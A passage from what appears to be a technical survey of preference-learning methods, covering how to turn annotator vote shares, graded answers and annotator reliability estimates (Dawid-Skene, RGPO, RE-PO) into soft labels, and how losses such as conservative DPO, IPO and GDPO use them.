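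*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) gives better evidence for a small c. The data were 3,113 sentence pairs, each with 100 votes on whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli drew smaller panels from the 100 votes, trained classifiers on the resulting labels and measured the KL divergence between the full human distribution and the model's predictions. With three votes per item, adding one imaginary vote to each of the three classes worsened the divergence from 0.160 to 0.209, while adding a third of a vote to each barely changed it, at 0.159. With ten votes, adding a third of a vote to each class lowered the divergence from 0.150 to 0.137, close to the 0.136 achieved with all 100 votes.

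Heavy smoothing also introduces an error that adding more pairs can't remove. If 90 percent of people prefer a response, five votes with c = 1 give an average label of (4.5 + 1)/7, or 0.79. A reward model trained on thousands of similar pairs would learn a probability of 0.79, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.3 instead of the correct 2.2. Raw vote shares would average 0.9. Smoothing is more useful when the model would otherwise fit individual pairs too closely.

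### Graded answers as probabilities

Developers often discard the detail in graded answers such as "slightly better". *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) notes that the Llama 3 team collected four grades of preference, merged the top two and discarded comparisons given either of the lower two. The paper proposes using each grade as a soft label. On a five-point scale, "better" might be 1, "slightly better" 0.75, "same" 0.5, "slightly worse" 0.25 and "worse" 0.

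This works if the grades are unbiased, meaning their average across annotators equals the share of the population that prefers the first response. Suppose that share is 0.8 and the scale has only "better", "same" and "worse". The grades are unbiased if 60 percent of annotators answer "better" and 40 percent "same", since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Liu and colleagues call this the wisdom of the crowd, after Francis Galton's 1907 report that 787 guesses at an ox's weight averaged 1,197 pounds, one pound short of the truth. To give the grades a numerical meaning, they suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75 percent of the population would prefer the response.

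Under this assumption, Liu and colleagues prove that graded and binary labels have the same expected loss, again because cross-entropy is linear in the label. Graded labels have an advantage when data is limited. They also prove that graded labels never give a higher Rademacher complexity than binary ones. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of models can fit random noise, and a lower value gives a tighter bound on the difference between training and test performance. Graded labels don't raise it because a label of 0.75 is the average of many binary labels that equal 1 in 75% of draws, so using the average removes the randomness of a single draw. The proof also covers DPO, but it only compares bounds, so it doesn't guarantee that a finer scale will produce a better model in a given run.

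Liu and colleagues used simulated annotators in their experiments. They treated the probabilities from a 27-billion-parameter reward model as the truth, generated labels at four levels of detail, and trained two small reward models on each. They then measured accuracy on RewardBench, a separate test set.

| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B accuracy (%) | Gemma 2 2B accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True probability | 81.9 | 87.0 |
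| Five levels | 81.0 | 85.8 |
| Three levels | 80.2 | 85.8 |
| Binary | 76.7 | 82.4 |

Most of the improvement came from adding a tie option. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, all four kinds of label gave accuracies within one percentage point of each other.

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the number of pairs fixed and varied the proportion of ties. When a quarter of the pairs were ties, the cross-entropy against the true probabilities fell from 1.04 to 0.33 for Llama and from 6.48 to 0.60 for Gemma. RewardBench accuracy hardly changed for Llama and rose by less than two points for Gemma, so the ties mostly corrected overconfidence. Training only on ties failed because a model can fit every tie by giving all responses the same score.

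The simulation generated unbiased grades by design, so it can't show whether real annotators give them. If everyone finds one response slightly better, the share who prefer it is 1 but the average grade is 0.75. The proposed guideline addresses this by having annotators estimate how many other people would agree, which is harder than stating a preference. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) cites cognitive science research that found people poorly calibrated when they give numerical estimates, though not generally overconfident on two-choice questions. For that reason, the study's annotators answered "yes", "no" or "unsure".

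Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Binary Preferences* that any fixed table of probabilities is arbitrary. One table assigns 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 to four grades. In the Bradley-Terry model, these probabilities correspond to score gaps of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62, so the table assumes that the gap for the strongest grade is almost five times the gap for the weakest. Afsharrad and colleagues instead learn the cut points between grades from the data. They set the probability of a grade at or below level k to σ(ζₖ − gap), where ζₖ is the cut point above that level, and fit the cut points and the scores together. On held-out data, the predicted grade was within one level of the annotator's about 85 percent of the time. Learning the cut points removes the need to choose probabilities by hand, but all annotators share the same cut points, so the model does not adjust for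 an annotator who uses "slightly better" unusually freely.

### Annotator distributions as targets

Vote shares and averaged grades are both estimates of a distribution of opinion. In an argument first circulated in 2025, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, hold that when annotators legitimately disagree, this distribution is the correct target for training and not a noisy measurement of one true label. A classifier already outputs a probability for each class. If p is the annotators' distribution and q the model's, the cross-entropy loss is

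H(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p, q).

The entropy H(p) doesn't depend on the model, so the loss is lowest when q matches p. A majority label puts all the probability on one class, so the model that minimizes the loss does the same, even where people are divided.

Singh and colleagues tested this on sentence pairs, politeness ratings and ambiguous images. Training on the full distribution raised accuracy from 51.8 to 55.3 percent on the sentence pairs and made no significant difference on the other two datasets. The model's uncertainty also followed human disagreement more closely on all three, although the correlation on the sentence pairs was still only 0.28. The researchers report that KL divergence from the annotators' distribution fell by 32 percent on average, but the reductions in their detailed results are 13, 16 and 32 percent, which average about 20.

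All of this evidence comes from classification, and Singh and colleagues leave text-generating language models to later work. Predicting which of two responses people prefer is a two-class problem, so the results are more relevant to reward models than to policies. As the earlier example showed, a policy trained with β = 0.1 would not reproduce a 60–40 split even if its training labels were perfect.

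Label smoothing softens every hard label by the same amount, so it requires no extra votes but gives the model no information about which items divide people. Kohli tried five strengths of it on the sentence pairs. It brought the model's probabilities closer to the human ones, but the correlation between the model's uncertainty and human disagreement stayed between 0.45 and 0.49, about the same as with hard labels. Training on the actual votes raised the correlation to 0.64.

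The most practical objection is that few datasets have enough votes to reveal a distribution, and that a share from three voters is mostly sampling noise. The second part is true only if annotators disagree often. Under the Beta prior, the weight N/(N + 2c) is also the fraction of the variation in vote shares that reflects real differences between pairs. With three votes, that fraction is 60 percent at c = 1, and it falls below half only when two random annotators agree on fewer than 62.5 percent of pairs.

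Three votes are much less informative about how divided people are on a particular item. In Kohli's data, the entropy of three votes correlated only 0.44 with the entropy of all 100, compared with 0.74 for ten votes and 0.85 for twenty. Models trained on the small panels did better than these correlations suggest, because random errors partly cancel across items. Training on three votes per item gave 81 percent of the improvement in KL divergence over majority labels that 100 votes gave, but only 51 percent of the improvement in tracking disagreement. Ten votes gave 91 and 74 percent. In a smaller experiment on content safety, which had two classes as preference data does, three votes gave 90 and 62 percent. Kohli used all the available items at every panel size, so the study doesn't show whether a fixed budget is better spent on more votes or more items.

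Training a model on one vote at a time may also reduce the harm from small panels. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) prove in *Same Target, Different Basins* that training on one randomly drawn vote per item in each pass has the same expected loss as training on the vote share. In image classification with five simulated votes per image, drawing votes lowered the log loss against the full human distribution from 0.586 to 0.560. The gain tended to be larger where the five votes were less representative. With the full distributions, the two methods performed about equally, and both clearly beat majority labels. The small-panel comparison used five training runs per setting, too few for any single result to remain significant after correction for multiple tests.

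Larger panels reduce sampling noise but don't remove annotators' mistakes. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) criticizes work on distributional labels for overlooking that the variation in these labels contains both signal and noise. Suppose one annotator in five answers at random and the rest all prefer the same response. As more people vote, that response's share of the vote will approach 0.9, not 1.

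## Weighting annotators by how reliable they are

A vote from someone who answers at random should count for less than a vote from someone who is nearly always right, but equal-weight rules count both the same. A dataset that identifies its annotators often contains enough information to tell which ones are reliable, because careless people disagree with the rest of the panel more often than careful people do.

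### The Dawid-Skene model

The standard method comes from a 1979 paper by the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene, who wanted to combine several clinicians' conflicting judgments about the same patients. Their model assumes that each item has one true but unobserved answer and that annotators make mistakes independently of one another. In the simplest version, an annotator's reliability is a fixed probability of being right.

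Suppose two annotators who are right 90 percent of the time choose response A, and three who are right 60 percent of the time choose response B. If both responses were equally likely to be better beforehand, the odds in favor of A are

(0.9/0.1)² × (0.4/0.6)³ = 81 × 8/27 = 24.

A is therefore the better response with probability 24/25, or 96 percent, although B has the majority. In general, a vote from an annotator with reliability a multiplies the odds that the chosen response is better by a/(1 − a). Taking logarithms turns this into a weighted vote, where each annotator has weight log(a/(1 − a)). The weight is 2.2 for a reliability of 0.9, 0.41 for 0.6 and zero for 0.5, so one annotator at 0.9 outweighs five at 0.6.

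Nobody knows these reliabilities in advance, but rates of agreement reveal them. Two annotators with reliabilities a and b agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). It follows that

2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1).

Three annotators give three such equations, enough to solve for their three reliabilities. If the first and second agree on 74 percent of pairs, the first and third on 58 percent, and the second and third on 56 percent, their reliabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6.

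Real datasets have many annotators who each judge different pairs, so Dawid and Skene used expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between estimating the correct answers and each annotator's reliability. It can start by using the vote shares as initial probabilities that each response is the better one. The maximization step sets each annotator's reliability to the average current probability of the responses that person chose. Someone who chose three responses with probabilities 0.96, 0.8 and 0.3 gets a reliability of 0.69. The expectation step then uses the new reliabilities to recalculate the probabilities for every pair, as in the 24-to-1 example. The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. No round lowers the likelihood of the recorded votes, but the procedure can stop at a local maximum that isn't the best solution overall.

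Cruder weights can lose most of the benefit. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, simulated annotators who checked the categories of shop products. One scheme started everyone at a weight of 1, added 0.1 for each vote that matched the weighted consensus and subtracted 0.1 for each that didn't, keeping weights between 0 and 2. It barely improved on a majority vote. Anyone who agrees with the consensus more often than not moves towards the upper limit, so mediocre and excellent annotators end up with similar weights. Dawid-Skene recovered the labels much better, and a classifier trained on its labels also did better.

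In 2013, Xi Chen and colleagues extended the idea to pairwise rankings with a model called Crowd-BT. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, write its probability that annotator k reports preferring A to B as

qₖ σ(gap) + (1 − qₖ) σ(−gap),

where the gap is r(A) − r(B) and qₖ is the probability that the annotator reports the preference the scores imply. The scores link different comparisons, since votes on A against C and on C against B are also evidence about A against B. Crowd-BT can therefore estimate reliability even when annotators judged different pairs. But it ranks a fixed list of items, while preference datasets usually contain new responses for every prompt. For those, a reward model or a policy has to supply the scores.

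### What the posterior measures

The 96 percent in the example is the posterior probability that A is the correct label. Treating it instead as an estimate of the share of people who prefer A changes what the model learns.

Suppose 100 annotators, each right 70 percent of the time, split 60–40. With a lead of 20 votes, the odds that the majority is right are (0.7/0.3)²⁰, or about 23 million to 1. The posterior probability that the majority is right is therefore almost exactly 1, while the vote share is only 0.6. As more annotators vote, the posterior moves toward 0 or 1, while the vote share approaches the population's share.

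A reward model that fits the vote share learns a score gap of 0.41 for this pair, while fitting the posterior would require a gap of about 17. With DPO at β = 1, a policy that initially gave both responses equal probability would write the less popular one 40 percent of the time if it matched the vote share, and about once in 23 million times if it matched the posterior. The near-certain label is better when the responses are two solutions to an arithmetic problem, but when they are two styles of answer that 60 and 40 percent of people prefer, it would train the model to ignore the preference of the 40 percent.

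The votes give a reason to doubt the near-certain answer. If annotators are each right 70 percent of the time, they should split about 70–30, and with 100 of them, a 60–40 split is more than two standard errors from that. One such pair could be chance, but a dataset full of them would show that the annotator model is wrong, perhaps because some pairs are harder than others or because people want different things. The posterior depends only on the lead of 20 votes, so it can't reveal the problem.

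### Estimating reliability before training

Huang and colleagues presented Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), a DPO training method based on the Dawid-Skene model, at ICML 2026. RGPO first estimates how reliable the annotators are and what the true preferences are from the votes, then trains on those estimates.

The paper's signs are inconsistent, since +1 stands for one response in one passage and for the other in a later one. In a consistent version, each annotator records +1 for A, −1 for B or 0 for a tie, and the true preference T takes the same three values. Each annotator has a confusion matrix, a table whose entry C(t, k) is the probability that the annotator records k when T = t. The table can represent habits that a single accuracy figure can't, such as calling a tie whenever the choice is hard. For each pair, the expectation step computes

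P(T = t | votes) ∝ π(t) × C₁(t, y₁) × C₂(t, y₂) × …,

where π(t) is the overall frequency of true preference t and yⱼ is annotator j's vote. The maximization step sets C(t, k) to the fraction of the annotator's votes that were k, counting each pair in proportion to its current probability of T = t. It also sets π(t) to the average of those probabilities over all pairs. An annotator's reliability score is the average of the three diagonal entries C(t, t).

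RGPO trains on the most probable preference for each pair and drops the pair if a tie is most probable. This can happen even when most annotators picked a side. Suppose four similar annotators vote A, A, B and tie. When one response is truly better, each annotator picks it with probability 0.7, picks the other with probability 0.2 and calls a tie with probability 0.1. When the responses are truly equal, each annotator picks either response with probability 0.4 and calls a tie with probability 0.2. If all three outcomes have equal prior probability, the posterior is 50 percent for a tie, 39 percent for A and 11 percent for B, so RGPO drops the pair, although A would win an equal-weight vote.

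This raised the proportion of ties from 12 to 29 percent in MultiPref and from 12 to 32 percent in HelpSteer2. The MultiPref training set shrank from 9,177 pairs to 7,424.

The remaining pairs get weights that depend on how far reliable annotators agree. Leaving out tie votes, RGPO adds up the reliability scores on each side and divides by their total to get P, the share of reliability behind A. The consistency s is 1 minus the entropy of P:

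s = 1 + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂(1 − P).

The value of s is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when the two sides balance. The pair's DPO loss has a weight of ½(tanh(s/λ) + 1), with λ = 1 by default. If annotators with scores of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6 vote for A and one with 0.5 votes for B, P is 0.8 and the weight is 0.64. An evenly split pair gets 0.5 and a unanimous one 0.88, so the most contested pair still has more than half the weight of a unanimous one.

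Huang and colleagues removed each part in turn while training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on MultiPref. The figures are win rates in percent.

| Training method | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO with equal votes | 39.5 | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| RGPO without reliability estimation | 39.0 | 35.8 | 42.5 |
| RGPO without consistency weights | 40.1 | 37.5 | 45.4 |
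| Full RGPO | 40.7 | 38.3 | 46.6 |

Most of the gain came from estimating reliability and choosing pairs accordingly. The consistency weights did little without these steps. How the weights were scaled also mattered. Using s itself as the weight, which gives an evenly split pair no influence, left the length-corrected win rate at 35.5 percent, no better than DPO.

The full experiments covered both datasets, two base models (Llama 3 and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5) and three losses. The losses were DPO, IPO (which replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared error) and SimPO (which needs no reference policy). RGPO raised 32 of the 36 win rates, and 15 of those gains were statistically significant. Ten of the 15 were with SimPO, which trained badly on HelpSteer2. On that dataset, SimPO cut Llama's raw AlpacaEval win rate from 31.6 percent before preference training to 12.3 percent, and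 RGPO raised it only to 25.6 percent. The training settings list only one random seed, so some of the smaller differences may be variation between runs.

It is hard to tell how much of RGPO's gain comes from knowing which annotators are reliable, because RGPO also removes about a fifth of the pairs that equal voting would keep, and dropping close pairs might help by itself. The confidence filter described earlier helped less, but it removed only 4 percent of judgments. A fairer test would remove as many pairs as RGPO does, choosing those where the vote is closest when all annotators count equally. The smaller training set also explains the reported 19 percent drop in time per epoch, since the number of pairs fell by the same proportion.

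Another reason to doubt the HelpSteer2 results is that the six stand-in annotators may not correspond to actual people. Their reliability scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.70. Huang and colleagues see that spread and the higher win rates as further evidence that the stand-ins carry useful information. The win rates are weak evidence for this, because dropping ties could have raised them even if the reliability scores meant little.

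### Estimating reliability during training

RGPO needs several votes on the same pair. *Robust Enhanced Policy Optimization* (RE-PO; Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the policy itself as the other source of evidence, so one vote per pair is enough. Cao and colleagues originally called the method Latent Collective Preference Optimization, but had renamed it by the time they presented it at the ICLR conference in 2026.

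RE-PO applies the Crowd-BT formula to the policy's own preferences. Let p be the probability that the policy's current scores assign to the recorded winner being preferred, which for DPO is σ(β × m). Let η be the annotator's reliability. The probability w that the recorded label is correct is then

w = pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)].

The policy trains on w as a soft label, with the loss

−w log p − (1 − w) log(1 − p).

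In the exact version of the algorithm, the annotator's new reliability is the average of w over all the labels that person gave. In practice, RE-PO updates it after every batch:

η ← (1 − α)η + α × (average w for that annotator in the batch).

In the main experiments, η started at 0.9 and α was 0.1, so each batch moved the estimate a tenth of the way toward the new average.

Cao and colleagues' equations imply that a suspicious label loses influence but doesn't turn training toward the opposite preference, as long as η is above one half. The loss pushes the margin toward the recorded label with a strength proportional to w − p, and w is always larger than p under that condition. Cao and colleagues describe a stronger effect, in which the second term of the loss dominates when w is close to 0 and training does turn toward the opposite preference.

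| Policy's probability for the recorded winner, p | Probability that the label is correct, w (η = 0.9) | Strength of the push in RE-PO, w − p | Strength of the push in DPO, 1 − p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.99 |

DPO gives the most weight to the labels that conflict most strongly with the policy's own preferences, while RE-PO gives them very little. One label that RE-PO discounted was for a prompt that asked only for the category number of a text about a film. Both responses gave the right number and a short explanation, but the response labeled as better then added a long series of invented problems, some with wrong answers. RE-PO estimated about a 4 percent chance that this label was correct.

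The paper's convergence theorem for the reliability estimates assumes that the policy's preference probabilities already match the true ones exactly and are not all one half. Under that assumption, with unlimited data, repeated updates converge to the annotator's true reliability from any starting value strictly between 0 and 1. The true reliability is a fixed point of the update because the average probability that a label is correct equals the actual rate of correct labels. It is the only fixed point in that range because the likelihood is strictly concave in η.

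A real training run has to estimate the preferences and the annotators' reliability together, which is harder. If 60 percent of labels on a group of similar pairs favor the longer response, the true preference probability could be 0.6 with perfect annotators (η = 1), or 1 with annotators who are wrong 40 percent of the time. Agreement of 95 percent on some other pairs would narrow the possibilities by ruling out a reliability of 0.6. The theorem avoids this ambiguity by assuming that the preferences are known. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that RE-PO could assign high confidence to wrong labels if the starting model is badly misaligned.

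In a controlled test, they trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on labels with varying amounts of added noise, treating GPT-4o's choices as correct. The estimated reliabilities stayed close to the actual ones, both for a single annotator and for a noisy annotator alongside a stable one.

Most of the win-rate results come from datasets without annotator identities, so RE-PO treated all labels as coming from one annotator. RE-PO raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate from 28.5 to 35.5 percent for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with DPO, and from 40.8 to 44.1 percent for Llama 3, where label smoothing reached 41.3 percent. But label smoothing beat RE-PO on the same measure for Llama trained with SimPO. On MultiPref, where each annotator had a separate reliability, RE-PO raised the rate from 36.7 to 41.1 percent for Llama and from 28.8 to 31.8 percent for Mistral. Gains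 were similar with a different AI judge.

The seven-point gain for Mistral probably overstates the typical effect. When Cao and colleagues started η at 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55 instead of 0.9, the win rate was only about 31 percent. With α = 0.1 and a single annotator, less than 1 percent of the starting value remains after 50 batches, so a difference of more than four points is surprisingly large. The raw win rate stayed between 31.7 and 33.3 percent. Chance variation between runs may explain part of the gap.

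### Annotators who answer in reverse

An annotator might misread a rating scale and consistently mark the worse response as the better one. Discarding these votes would waste information. In the Dawid-Skene model, a vote for B from someone with a reliability of 0.1 multiplies the odds that A is better by nine.

Hosseini and colleagues make the reversal explicit by giving each annotator a trust value α, which multiplies the score gap:

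P(annotator prefers A to B) = σ(α × gap).

A positive α means the annotator follows the shared scores, zero means their answers carry no information, and a negative α means their answers are reversed. The trust values and the scores are learned together. Unlike in Crowd-BT, errors keep getting rarer as the gap between scores grows. At a gap of 6, an annotator with q = 0.8 in Crowd-BT still picks the worse response about 20 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for one with α = 0.5. Crowd-BT therefore suits annotators who occasionally click the wrong button, while trust values suit those who have trouble telling close responses apart.

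Votes alone can't show which annotators are reversed, because reversing every score and every trust value leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The agreement equations have the same ambiguity: reliabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 fit the three agreement rates as well as 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Hosseini and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by starting with equal trust in every annotator and every score at zero, so that the first update follows the majority.

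Hosseini and colleagues tested this on simulated annotators. With three reliable annotators and one reversed, and equal starting scores, training found the correct direction in all 200 runs. The average trust value was about 0.84 for the reliable annotators and −0.84 for the reversed one. When the starting scores were large and random, training succeeded in only 36 percent of runs. With one reliable annotator and three reversed, training from equal scores never found the correct direction. Across every possible mix of ten reliable, random and reversed annotators, it succeeded about 99 percent of the time when reliable annotators outnumbered reversed ones, and failed when there were more reversed annotators than reliable ones. An annotator who reversed only some answers at random received little weight rather than a negative weight. The method also produced better policies than equal weighting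 on simulated robot-control tasks, but they did not test it on language models.

### When the unreliable annotators share a taste

All of these methods measure reliability against a single set of true preferences, which majority votes largely determine. Annotators who consistently prefer something else can therefore look unreliable. This is a serious objection for preference data, because Zhang and colleagues attributed most of the disagreement they examined to causes other than simple noise.

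Suppose seven of ten annotators like thorough answers and three like brief ones. On half the pairs, length is irrelevant and all ten prefer the better response. On the other half, one answer is thorough and the other is brief. Each annotator votes for their preferred response 90 percent of the time. A single-truth model will give the seven a reliability of about 0.9. The other three match the answer it treats as correct 90 percent of the time on the first half and 10 percent on the second, so their reliability is about 0.5 and their votes have no weight, even on the pairs where they are as accurate as the others. If every pair turned on length, their reliability would be about 0.1, and the model would count each of their votes for a brief answer as strong evidence for the thorough one.

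Huang and colleagues reply that their latent preference is meant only to summarize diverse votes, not to impose one objectively correct answer. RGPO also drops inferred ties and gives contested pairs less weight, and the researchers attribute the lowest reliability scores in MultiPref mainly to people who had judged very few pairs. These points reduce the problem but don't remove it, because when RGPO does infer a winner, it trains the policy toward that response, and nothing in the loss represents the people who preferred the other one.

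Cao and colleagues define the true label as the one an annotator would have given without making an error, which assumes that error-free annotators would agree. They interpret the low-scoring annotators in MultiPref as noisy. Their examples of discounted labels look like mistakes, but the examples come from a dataset that doesn't identify annotators, so they can't show whether the low scorers in MultiPref were careless or had different tastes.

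A developer can check for this by measuring how often low-scoring annotators agree with one another. Two people with a reliability of 0.5 who err independently should agree on half the pairs. In the example, any two of the three who like brief answers agree on 82 percent. The repeated questions described earlier also help. If either check finds a coherent group, the developer needs to estimate that group's preferences separately, and to decide as a separate matter whose preferences the final model should follow.

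### Few votes and shared mistakes

A confusion matrix for three possible answers has six free parameters per annotator. Someone who judged 20 pairs provides only about seven judgments for each true answer, too few to estimate those parameters well. In MultiPref, RGPO gave some of these annotators scores below 0.4, close to the one third that random answers would earn, even though it had too little data to show that they were careless. RE-PO instead tends to rate annotators with few judgments as reliable, because the starting value, 0.9 by default, still has 59 percent of the weight in an annotator's score after their votes have appeared in five batches. Adding imaginary judgments that match the average annotator would keep the estimates for these people near the average until they had made enough real judgments.

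Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, measured how much small samples worsen combined ratings, using AI judges in place of people. The study drew 100 random panels of five judges from ten language models and had them rate news summaries (SummEval), chatbot replies (Topical-Chat) and translations (WMT22). It then combined each panel's ratings in several ways and calculated the rank correlation between the combined ratings and human ratings, using either 50 items or the whole dataset.

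| Method | SummEval, 50 items / all | Topical-Chat, 50 items / all | WMT22, 50 items / all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 0.518 / 0.543 | 0.715 / 0.703 | 0.441 / 0.434 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.536 / 0.558 | 0.718 / 0.705 | 0.439 / 0.438 |
| Dawid-Skene | 0.514 / 0.561 | 0.702 / 0.717 | 0.420 / 0.438 |
| AGORA | 0.545 / 0.568 | 0.728 / 0.729 | 0.450 / 0.439 |

Dawid-Skene did worse than a plain average on all three datasets when it had only 50 items, but better on all three when it had all the items. Two other models from crowdsourcing research, GLAD and MACE, stayed within 0.01 of the plain average throughout. The trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest ratings and has no parameters to estimate, achieved much of the possible gain on the summaries.

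Ahn's own method, AGORA, needs less data because it uses the order of the rating scale. On a five-point scale, Dawid-Skene estimates 20 probabilities for each judge. AGORA estimates five numbers: four thresholds for using the scale and one value for how sharply the judge's ratings rise with quality. It also learns how qualities such as coherence and relevance are correlated, so ratings of one help estimate the other. Ahn shows that, when judges differ only modestly in reliability, the number of items AGORA needs to beat the plain average falls with the square of the variation between them, so doubling the variation cuts the number to about a quarter. The gains are small, at most 0.027 over the plain average, and are for ratings of single items. A version for pairwise choices also matched or beat its competitors, though Ahn derived those choices from the ratings.

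More votes don't help when annotators make the same mistakes. Suppose the two annotators in the opening example with a reliability of 0.9 learned the task from the same misleading guide and always make the same errors. Their two votes then count as one, so the odds for A fall from 24 to 2.7, and the posterior probability of A falls from 96 to 73 percent.

Shared mistakes also distort the estimated reliabilities. Suppose one annotator is right 90 percent of the time, and two others are right 70 percent of the time but always give the same answer. The first agrees with each of the others on 66 percent of pairs, and those two agree on 100 percent. Solving the agreement equations gives those two a reliability of 1 and the best annotator only 0.66. Language models from the same family may share errors like this. AGORA still beat the plain average in 96 percent of panels that contained two related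 models, so moderate dependence need not ruin the method. But Ahn warns that the combined ratings inherit any bias that all the judges share. Analyzing the votes cannot reveal such a bias, because it doesn't make the judges disagree. Finding it takes labels from outside the panel, such as an expert's answers on a random sample of pairs.

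## Putting the probabilities into the training loss

A soft label can set the target probability for a pair or only the strength of the training push. Some losses train the policy until its preference probability for a 3–2 vote reaches 0.6, and then stop. Others push the policy toward certainty on that pair, as they would after a unanimous vote, but more gently. Papers often call both methods training on soft labels.

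### Losses with a stopping point

For a hard label, DPO's loss is −log σ(βm), where m is the log-ratio margin of the winner over the loser. With a soft label p for the first response, the simplest extension takes m as that response's margin over the second and averages the loss over the two possible winners:

−p log σ(βm) − (1 − p) log σ(−βm).

This loss is cross-entropy with p as the target. Eric Mitchell proposed it in 2023 as conservative DPO, with one value of p for the whole dataset to allow for labels being flipped at a constant rate. Later papers also use the name when p varies from pair to pair.

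Training pushes the margin upward with a strength of

β × (p − σ(βm)).

The push is positive while the policy's implied preference probability, σ(βm), is below the label, and negative once it is above. It vanishes when the two match, at

m = log(p / (1 − p)) / β.

With β = 0.1, the stopping point is 4.1 for a label of 0.6, 13.9 for 0.8 and 46 for 0.99. A label of 1 gives ordinary DPO, which has no finite stopping point. Even finite stopping points allow large changes, since a margin of 13.9 multiplies the policy's odds of writing the first response rather than the second by about a million.

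The loss never reaches zero on a pair that voters disagree on. For a label of 0.6, it is 0.693 when the policy equals the reference policy and 0.673 at its minimum. On a dataset full of close votes, the average loss will barely fall even if training works as intended.

Conservative DPO also lets a developer mix hard labels with probabilities. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses hard labels where a person's answer is available and AI-predicted probabilities everywhere else. In the training experiments, which used synthetic personas in place of people, the researchers revealed the true answers for 20 percent of comparisons, favoring a designated group and the personas whose preferences the AI predicted worst. This closed 75 to 86 percent of the gap in preference prediction between a policy trained only on AI predictions and one trained only on true answers.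 Training on a revealed answer keeps widening the margin between the two responses without limit, while training on a prediction of 0.8 stops widening it at 13.9.

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) has a stopping point even for hard labels. Its loss is (m − 1/(2β))², so training aims for a margin of 1/(2β), which is 5 at β = 0.1. Averaging over the two possible winners gives, apart from a constant,

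(m − (2p − 1)/(2β))².

The target now grows in a straight line with p, whereas conservative DPO's target grows without limit as p approaches 1.

| Soft label | Stopping margin, conservative DPO (β = 0.1) | Stopping margin, soft IPO (β = 0.1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 0.99 | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 1 | none | 5.0 |

*C2-DPO* (2025) points out that ordinary IPO is itself a kind of soft labeling. Its target is βm = 0.5, which implies a preference probability of σ(0.5), or about 0.62, even when the vote was unanimous.

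Values of β aren't always comparable between papers, because some include β in the margin. *One Goal, Many Challenges* (2025) gives IPO's target for the plain log-ratio margin as 1/(2β²) instead of 1/(2β), which at β = 0.1 is 50 instead of 5. Cho and colleagues multiply the margin by β before subtracting 1/(2β), which implies the same target.

### Losses that only change the strength of the push

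*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* proposes Geometric Direct Preference Optimization (GDPO). *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) uses the same abbreviation for an unrelated method, Group Distributional Preference Optimization.

GDPO replaces the winner's probability with a weighted geometric average of both responses' probabilities, π(A)^p × π(B)^(1−p). For the loser it swaps the exponents, and it treats the reference policy the same way. Exact averages would need normalizing constants, which the method ignores. After taking logarithms, the margin becomes pm − (1 − p)m, or (2p − 1)m, and the loss is

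−log σ(β(2p − 1)m).

Conservative DPO averages the losses for the two possible winners, while GDPO averages their margins and computes a single loss from the result. The push is now

β(2p − 1) × σ(−β(2p − 1)m).

This is zero at every margin if p = 0.5. For any larger p it is positive at every finite margin, so GDPO has no stopping point. Given enough training on the split pair alone, it would make the policy as one-sided as a majority label would.

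A developer can also multiply each pair's ordinary DPO loss by a weight, as RGPO does with its consistency weights. The table compares the push from each method, divided by β, for a pair with a label of 0.6 and β = 0.1. The last column uses a weight of 2p − 1, which is 0.2 for this pair.

| Margin | DPO on the majority label | Conservative DPO | GDPO | DPO with a weight of 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
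| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4.1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.27 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 40 | 0.02 | −0.38 | 0.06 | 0.004 |

The three soft methods are identical at a margin of zero, where training starts, and differ only as the margin grows. Conservative DPO therefore makes almost no updates at the start to pairs with labels near 0.5, although the GDPO paper criticizes it for updating such pairs unnecessarily. If training on other pairs later moves the margin of such a pair, conservative DPO pulls the two responses back to the odds they had under the reference policy, while GDPO lets the pair drift.

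GDPO is ordinary DPO with a separate β for each pair, equal to β(2p − 1). *SP2DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves that no set of fixed weights can reproduce the effect of this variation in β. A smaller β weakens the push at first but also makes it fade more slowly as the margin grows. Once margins pass about 25 in the example, GDPO pushes the split pair harder than a unanimous pair with the same margin. At a margin of 40, it pushes the split pair three times as hard. So GDPO gives less weight to close votes early in training, but not necessarily later.

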